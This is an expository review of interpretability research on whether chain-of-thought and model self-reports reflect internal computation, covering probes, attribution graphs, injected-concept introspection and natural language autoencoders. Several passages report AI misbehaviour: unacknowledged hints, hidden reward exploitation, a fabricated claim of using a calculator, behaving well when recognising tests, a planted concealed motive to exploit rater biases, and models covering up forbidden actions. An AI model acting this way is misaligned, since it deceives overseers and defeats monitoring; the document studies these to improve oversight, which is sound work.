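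One obstacle is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times, because the model has to pick the last of many similar entries. Kraus and colleagues avoided this by having the chain record changes instead of values. If a cell has changed from 0 to 1 twice and from 1 to 0 once, it must now contain 1, and the model can work this out by counting. They also gave each cell its own label, which requires a vocabulary that grows with the problem. They proved that, with both techniques, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine on longer problems than it was trained on. Similar formats also improved the results of existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on some of the tasks they tested.

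So written steps can be essential to an answer, but Levy and colleagues argue that this doesn't make them an explanation. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard while their memory is wiped every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. They might do several calculations before writing down one result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. Unlike the person, models also store activations from earlier tokens, but these can be recomputed from the text, so only the tokens have to persist.

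Levy and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the ones before it, so it needs the first five to get 42. But those five numbers don't show which formula it uses. The program could also write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract 10 whenever it reads a number back. It would work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

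These examples prove that steps can be useful without being faithful, but not that the steps models write are usually unfaithful. Training on human text makes a model more likely to use "5" to mean five. Levy and colleagues state as a general fact that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, at least for arithmetic.

### Arithmetic worked out on the page

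Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for the moment when a model computes each intermediate value. One kind of problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?", where C is irrelevant. Three worked examples showed the model how to write out the steps, here B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. They trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, and no equation appeared in both the training and the test problems. The table gives the best accuracy of any probe for Qwen2.5-7B.

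| Variable | Before the model starts writing | While it writes |
|---|---|---|
| B, needed for the answer | 47.7% | 100% |
| A, the answer | 17.2% | 100% |
| C, irrelevant | 43.7% | 23.7% |

If the model had worked out the answer before writing its steps, a probe should have found A before the writing began, unless the model stored it in a form that linear probes can't read. The middle figure for B suggests that the model sometimes partly calculates B while reading. It never seems to finish calculating C, which it doesn't need.

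Patching supports this interpretation. On a version of the task without C, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a different problem. Replacing them at the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, but replacing them at the original question hardly ever did. The most influential step was usually the most recent one containing the necessary value. Probe results were similar in eight other models, although in some model families the original question had a weak influence on the intermediate value.

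Here the chain seems faithful in the sense that matters most, because the model computes each value roughly when it writes it. But these are one-digit problems in a fixed format, and the researchers chose them so that the model would need the steps.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

A chain of thought is an incomplete account if it omits something that changed the answer. Researchers test for this by putting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

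Unlike the models in that study, the two tested in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) had been trained to write long chains of thought. The paper added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

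Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. Where a hint had changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5% for those that relied on consistency.

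This variation arises partly because it is hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Keyword searches also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this gap to suggest that models recognise the hint internally and suppress it in their answers. But a chain of thought is also output, and a final answer may leave out the hint simply because it is a short summary.

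*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Even so, someone relying on their chains of thought to detect outside influence would miss many cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It takes chains that fail the hint test and replaces each with three dots. If the answer changes, the written steps were influencing it. For example, a model might be given a hint in favour of B and then reject the other options using arguments it relies on. Such a chain would be incomplete but not false, though the hint could still have determined which arguments the model generated.

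### Three chains from one model

Attribution graphs can show what happens inside a model when a hint affects its reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find a square root or a cosine as one step of a longer calculation.

In the first case, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote 0.8, and the graph shows that it reached that answer by computing the square root of 64.

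In the second, the model needed cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It had no calculator, but it wrote that it had used one and gave a number. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing. The researchers couldn't rule out that their method had missed something, such as a general tendency to guess cosines near 1 or −1.

In the third case, the model needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, the model divides the user's 4 by 5 and writes the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

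The researchers then changed the suggested answer. For the cosine, the model's chain of thought always ended at the number the user had suggested. For the square root, the model always reached the right answer, though its reasoning included some second-guessing.

In the third case, the model divided 4 by 5 as an intermediate step, and the result, 0.8, affected what came next. So it was reasoning internally in the sense used here, but the chain described a different calculation. A reader who saw only the text could easily think the first and third chains described the model's calculations equally accurately.

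The graphs don't explain why the model used the hint, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. The researchers also knew what to look for, and finding such a case among thousands of ordinary chains of thought would be much harder.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

A simpler way to test whether an answer depends on a chain is to alter the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with meaningless filler. According to the summary of their results in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), cutting a chain short often made no difference to the answer, especially in larger models. How much answers depended on the chain varied considerably between tasks. The dependence was greatest in the AQuA and LogiQA problem sets, possibly because the models could hardly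 solve those problems without a chain.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this explanation more directly. Jia and Mu took chains of thought in which Gemma-2-9B had reached a correct answer, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could then ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BBH).

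| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Altered chains that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the GSM8K chains and sentences in the others. When they swapped the two, altered sentences misled the model in only 6.5% of GSM8K chains, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of chains on BBH's multistep arithmetic. Task difficulty evidently mattered far more than the kind of alteration. The BBH figure in the table may still be too high, since human annotators looked at one sample of supposed BBH errors and decided that the model had ignored the alteration in 40% of them.

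The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors less often overall, so the difference between easy and hard tasks was smaller.

A model that recovers from an altered step may still have used the original one, because the question is still in the prompt and the model can redo the calculation. Recovery therefore doesn't show that chains on easy tasks are decorative, as Jia and Mu call them. The same problem comes up when researchers ablate a component and another takes over. To tell whether the model relied on the original step, researchers would need to look at its activations in the unaltered run, as Kudo and colleagues did.

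Another problem is that chains often state the answer outright. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mainly follows text such as "the answer is X", regardless of the earlier steps. If so, corrupting the middle of a complete chain would have little effect on the answer, even if the model had needed those steps to write the conclusion. Jia and Mu's method avoids part of this problem by deleting everything after the altered step. But some of their alterations state a wrong answer, which the model may sometimes have copied without following any argument.

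### When the answer is settled early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) left the chains intact and measured how early each one's final answer could be predicted. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model (120 billion). At many points in each chain, they compared three predictions. The first came from a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, since probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The second was the answer the model gave when they interrupted it and made it answer immediately. The third came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the chain so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

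On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the beginning, long before the reader could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rise in the probe's accuracy and the rise in the reader's accuracy during the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

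In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. Before the model had written anything, the probe's confidence in one answer was above 90%, and it didn't change afterward. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a print command would output in Python 3. The probe first assigned high confidence to the answer that was right for Python 2, then switched to a different answer when the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

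Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative, but the evidence doesn't establish the pretence that word suggests. A probe that predicts the eventual answer may have detected a strong first guess, which is worth checking against the other options even if checking rarely changes the result. The reader was also told to make no prediction if the text was insufficient, so its early accuracy was almost bound to be lower.

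Even on easy questions, changes of mind in the text seem to be related to the model's internal state. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence started above 90% and never fell below it. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common in those chains as in the rest (0.020 per step compared with 0.045). But there was no consistent order between changes in the text and changes in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the text tended to change after the prediction, while for GPT-OSS it tended to change first.

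The probe also made it possible to stop generation early. On MMLU, accepting the probe's answer once its confidence reached 95% kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, which has harder questions, an 80% threshold kept the same share of accuracy with 50% fewer tokens. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer on both benchmarks.

These results matter for safety because developers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading chains of thought. Jia and Mu see a dilemma for this approach. On easy tasks the chain may carry no information, and on hard ones a bad step can affect the answer before anyone intervenes. The second concern seems too pessimistic, because an observer can often read a finished chain before anyone acts on the answer. Young cites an argument that chains can remain useful for monitoring without matching the internal computation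 exactly. A plan to cheat that appears in the chain is informative even if the chain is wrong about how the model arrived at the plan.

The first half is likely to get worse as models improve, because how hard a task is depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could predict the final answer earlier in the largest model than in smaller ones. Some recent models, as described earlier, can already combine two or three facts without writing any steps. Later models may therefore not need to write out their reasoning on tasks where earlier models did.

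### Can a model report its own internal state?

A model that explains itself badly might still be able to report simpler facts about its activations. Conversation alone can't show whether it can, because training text is full of people describing their thoughts and a model can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study from 2025, therefore changed a model's activations and checked whether its reports changed too.

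The researchers built a steering vector for each concept from contrasting prompts, such as one in capital letters and a control. They told the model that they might inject a thought, added the vector to its residual stream and asked whether it noticed anything. When they added the capital-letters vector, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

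At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials. The model reported something unusual before the injected concept had appeared in its text, so it can't have noticed by reading its own output. But researchers can verify only the detection and the name. The model also described the thought as overly intense, and it may have made up that description.

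Another experiment put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When the researchers asked about the word, the model described it as an accident. If they had also injected "bread" into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model described it as intentional. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to determine whether a word was intended, and altering them can make its answer wrong.

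Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the highest rate at any layer, counting only coherent answers and averaging over injection strengths.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
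| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When the models named the wrong concept, their guesses had little to do with the right one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. The correct names may come from the injection itself, because adding a concept to a model's activations makes the model more likely to mention that concept anyway. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, correct identifications fell sharply.

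Even the detections need careful controls. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself, so at those layers the injection may only have made it more likely to say yes to this kind of question. At one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these at that setting, so some real detection probably remains.

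A model's denials can be misleading too. *Latent Introspection* found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anyone had injected a concept, while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A test with a single prompt could therefore badly underestimate what a model can report.

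### Which activations a model can talk about

The J-space may explain why models can report some of their internal states but not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before the model named it. When the researchers replaced the J-lens vector for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

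They then split a fuller representation of each concept into a J-space part and a remainder, as in the earlier experiment on intermediate steps. Here the J-space part held only 6–7% of the variation. To compare the two parts fairly, they scaled both to the same size before using them to swap one item for another.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's five likeliest outputs |
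|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

Preventing the remainder from changing the J-space reduced the remainder's effect from 5% to zero. The model's reports therefore depended on a small part of its representation of the concept. Some advantage for this part was again to be expected, but the model could apparently report the much larger remainder only through the J-space.

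A variant of the injection test gave a similar result. The researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely guess for the thought was "elephant", which had already appeared in the J-lens while the model read the question. When the researchers injected the J-lens vector for another concept, such as "lightning", into the user's message, the model named that concept in most trials. Because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, this shows only that the J-space can supply the content of a report, not that the model notices an injection.

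This may explain Haiku's false claim that it carried the 1. As described earlier, Sonnet 4.5 can hold the result of an addition in its J-space, although the addition apparently happens elsewhere. Such a model could report the sum but would have to reconstruct how it got there, most likely from the explanations of addition in its training text. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two results come from different models.

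## When can a convincing explanation of a model's internals be wrong?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 was plausible but wrong. Researchers' explanations of a model can also be wrong, even when experiments seem to support them.

### Patches that open an unused path

Some interventions change a single direction in an activation and leave the rest alone. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can produce the predicted answer even if the model never uses that direction. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to see how. For an input x, the neurons hold

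(x, 0, x)

and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The first neuron contains x, but the output ignores it. The second could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third does any work.

Suppose a researcher tests the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two neurons. The reading along it is 1 when x = 1 and 5 when x = 5, so the direction appears to store x. To raise the reading in the x = 1 run from 1 to 5, the patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons. The three neurons then hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the direction stored x, but the change passes through the second neuron, which is normally idle.

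Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. They removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. This should make no difference if the model uses the direction, but it eliminated most of the effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that, by this definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The check takes little effort and is worth running, whoever is right about the definition.

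The same worry applies to the J-lens swaps, because they also change chosen directions. The worry is least convincing for the arithmetic swaps, where the same new number would have to have different effects through an idle path depending on which step it replaced.

### Components that fill in for one another

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, when other components compensate for its loss. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early example. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that a later attention layer often compensated for an ablated one in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. If a layer contributes 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later layer adds 2 more when the first is ablated, the score falls by only 1.

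Researchers can't use a fixed factor to correct for the way later components compensate for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this compensation is usually incomplete, varies a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshoots. A better remedy is to hold later components at their original values during the ablation, which isolates the ablated component's direct contribution. This leaves out its indirect effects, so researchers also need to run the ablation without holding later components fixed.

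### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. At least two procedures compute it:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

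(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A network could test whether exactly one of A and B is true by checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or by checking whether either "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true. These two procedures give the same output for all four possible inputs but use different intermediate results. When A and B are both true, "A or B" is true in the first procedure, while both intermediate results in the second are false. Intervening on the intermediate results may not settle which procedure a network follows, because Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could pass such causal tests in the same network. They also found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour, and more than one acceptable interpretation of a single circuit.

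These networks are tiny, and it is unclear how common the problem is in language models, where nobody can search every candidate explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may be good enough for many purposes.

Whether rival explanations undermine the claim that a model reasons internally depends on what they disagree about. Two explanations of the Dallas prompt could both include a representation of Texas but differ over which attention head moves it, and the model would be reasoning internally either way. A rival that explained the same experiments without any representation of Texas would be a much bigger problem for that claim.

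### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction requires a mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, but doesn't limit how complicated that mapping may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every network counts as implementing every algorithm that gives the same outputs.

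Suppose a model has only memorised "Dallas → Austin" and "Oakland → Sacramento", and a researcher wants to show that the model first finds the state and then looks up its capital.

1. The two prompts produce different activations at some layer, so the activation identifies the prompt.
2. The mapping can therefore label the Dallas activation "Texas" and the Oakland activation "California". It works out the state itself, like a lookup table attached to the network.
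3. The researcher now takes the Dallas run and changes the label to "California". The mapping has to turn the changed label back into an activation.
4. Nothing restricts which activation it picks, so it picks one from which the rest of the network outputs "Sacramento".

Every swap succeeds, even though the states exist only in the mapping. The general proof assumes that each layer preserves enough information to tell inputs apart and that some activation exists for every output the algorithm might require.

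The researchers also showed this experimentally by fitting flexible mappings to language models with random weights. These models can't do the indirect-object task, but the mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on it.

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search, because a rotation can't memorize which state each city is in. But this restriction assumes that models store concepts as directions, so it would miss a concept stored in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers should at least test a mapping on cities and questions it wasn't fitted to. The state swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger evidence than the general argument might suggest, because the Texas and California features came from a transcoder that wasn't fitted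 to make the swap succeed.

### Dead salmon and random networks

Researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity in response. They had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, testing 8,000 regions of noise will produce about eight false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against an explicit alternative.

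In one of the clearest cases, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary transformers and on transformers with random weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). An automatic procedure labelled the autoencoders' features and scored how well the labels predicted the features' activity. The scores were similar for both kinds of transformer.

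An autoencoder can find features with accurate labels even in a random network, because the network still passes on information about the words in its input. For example, a feature might be active whenever the word "Tuesday" appears, which makes "Tuesday" an accurate label for it. A good label score is therefore poor evidence that a model learned or uses the feature, although this doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

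### What attribution graphs leave out

The published attribution graphs come mostly from the roughly one in four prompts for which the method gave satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues say that they chose successful cases, and that even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does, so we can't infer from them how often Claude 3.5 Haiku works in neat steps. Prompts with unreadable graphs might involve messier processes, or concepts missing from the transcoder.

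If a large part of the influence on "Austin" came from an error node, that node could hide a second route to the answer. The graph's match with the model's output can't rule this out, because the error nodes guarantee that match.

A transcoder can also reproduce a network's outputs using a different method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a 2025 note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a network that computes absolute values. Given (−2, 3, −1), the network should output (2, 3, 1). A transcoder that follows the general rule needs one feature per number, with a total activation of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A single feature that activates only on this exact input and writes the whole output needs an activation of only √14, or about 3.7. The training penalty on total activation therefore favours the memorised answer if the input occurs often enough. A researcher reading this transcoder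 would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised the answer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare such a replacement to a laboratory animal used to study another species. Findings about the substitute apply to the original only if the two are alike in the relevant way. They accept that interventions such as the state swap reduce the problem, because researchers read the effects from the original model's output.

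### Patterns in latent thoughts

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, reason without writing words. Before answering, such a model feeds its last activation vector back in as the next input several times, instead of choosing a token each time. Researchers call these vectors latent thoughts, and had reported that those in a model called Coconut seemed to represent several paths through a graph at once and gradually narrow to the right one, as a breadth-first search would. In another model, CODI, the logit lens had shown intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

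Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same patterns in models that lacked the supposed cause. They trained versions of GPT-2 small on both kinds of problem. One control, which followed Coconut's training schedule but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned pause tokens, showed the same search-like pattern. On arithmetic, intermediate results appeared under the logit lens more often in this control than in CODI. A Coconut model trained with a disrupted schedule still fed its vectors back, yet its search pattern was reversed, starting strong and weakening with depth.

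The researchers then removed the thoughts when testing the models:

| Model | Graph problems | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, disrupted schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut evidently did not need its apparent search through the graph to solve the graph problems. Its thoughts might still have influenced the answer when present, with the model using another route when they were absent. To test this, the researchers ran each model on a different problem and patched in the thoughts from the original problem. On graph problems, this restored almost none of the original answer, while patching the prompt positions restored much of it.

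The thoughts did matter on arithmetic. In both Coconut models and in CODI, patching all the thoughts together restored more of the original behaviour than patching the prompt did. Much of their influence was concentrated in a few directions. Thoughts with little influence hardly changed from one step to the next, while influential ones changed in a more structured way.

Coconut's drop to 7.7% may overstate how much it depends on its thoughts, since removing them also puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The version with the disrupted schedule had trained with varying numbers of thoughts, which might be why it did better without them. The models are also very small, but the finding about controls doesn't depend on size. If a pattern appears without its supposed mechanism, the pattern alone can't be evidence for that mechanism.

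### Activations put into words

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces

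‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5, given the text before each activation, guessed what a language model would be thinking at that point. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. The descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in activations after training on the summaries and 60–80% by the end of reinforcement learning.

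NLAs have helped researchers find things they weren't looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question was in English but the reply was still in its original language.

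In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA, it had worked out 491 beforehand and went back to that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that "ends in 91" features were already active while the model read the problem.

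The researchers could also edit a description and turn the edit into a change in activation. For the carrot couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words, and added the difference between the original and edited descriptions' reconstructions to the activation at the line break. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

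Since the word "mouse" was in the edited text, the change may just have made that word more likely. A second edit avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, and did so more effectively than a random change. The edit mentioned no particular answer, so it seems to have altered how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

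### Does a good reconstruction need a true description?

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims. On ordinary text, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details, according to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, it might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because those are more often true.

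Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection than the error rate, which is that a description can identify an activation without correctly saying what the activation does. They imagine an NLA describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half of that description. If the second half instead said, falsely, that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, not because the claim was false.

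*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this on Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, Claude wrote false statements about each text, instead of sensible guesses, for the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Even the normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

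One reason may be that a description needs only a little true information to be useful. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else, and an NLA trained only on paragraphs about the last token reached 67%. The false claims might also carry usable information if they vary systematically with the text. Reinforcement learning does remove some false claims. When Claude ended every description by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, training removed the sentence within 100 steps, because a sentence that never varies can't help distinguish one activation from another.

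This was a small model trained on little data, and the Opus 4.6 NLA is far more accurate. Still, the experiment confirms that an NLA can get a high reconstruction score when almost all of its text is false. An NLA's claims therefore need evidence other than the reconstruction score, such as the evidence found for the mouse rhyme and the Russian replies.

Such evidence is hardest to get where NLAs would be most useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the reply if the NLA's description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. They counted more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. In real coding sessions, they counted 4%. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made test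 prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards representing a test.

These checks show that the NLA detects something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to the same changes, so the checks don't establish that the model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the percentages as the strength of any belief. On one evaluation, the NLA's output showed fewer signs of awareness than the model's own text.

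A more demanding test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit the biases of the system that rated it, and to hide this. The researchers had planted this motive, so they knew the right answer. An automated investigator with an NLA could identify the motive without seeing the model's training data, but investigators with sparse autoencoders didn't do so reliably. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general motive behind them.

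### How laboratories changed their aims

Many of these problems are most serious for attempts to explain a whole network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that this was no longer its main focus. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own work. Sparse autoencoders still had substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair kept the team from getting clean information from causal interventions. Most existing methods also struggled with long chains of thought and with models that act through tools.

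The team now prefers to measure progress on concrete tasks, starting with the simplest method that might work. In its main example, which comes from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still treats reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

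One reader disagreed with the proposal, commenting that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped measuring what they cared about. That is a fair criticism, and reconstruction scores illustrate the problem. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving these scores for sparse autoencoders and later judged that the work had taught it little about whether the method was useful.

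Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what models write may therefore catch fewer problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

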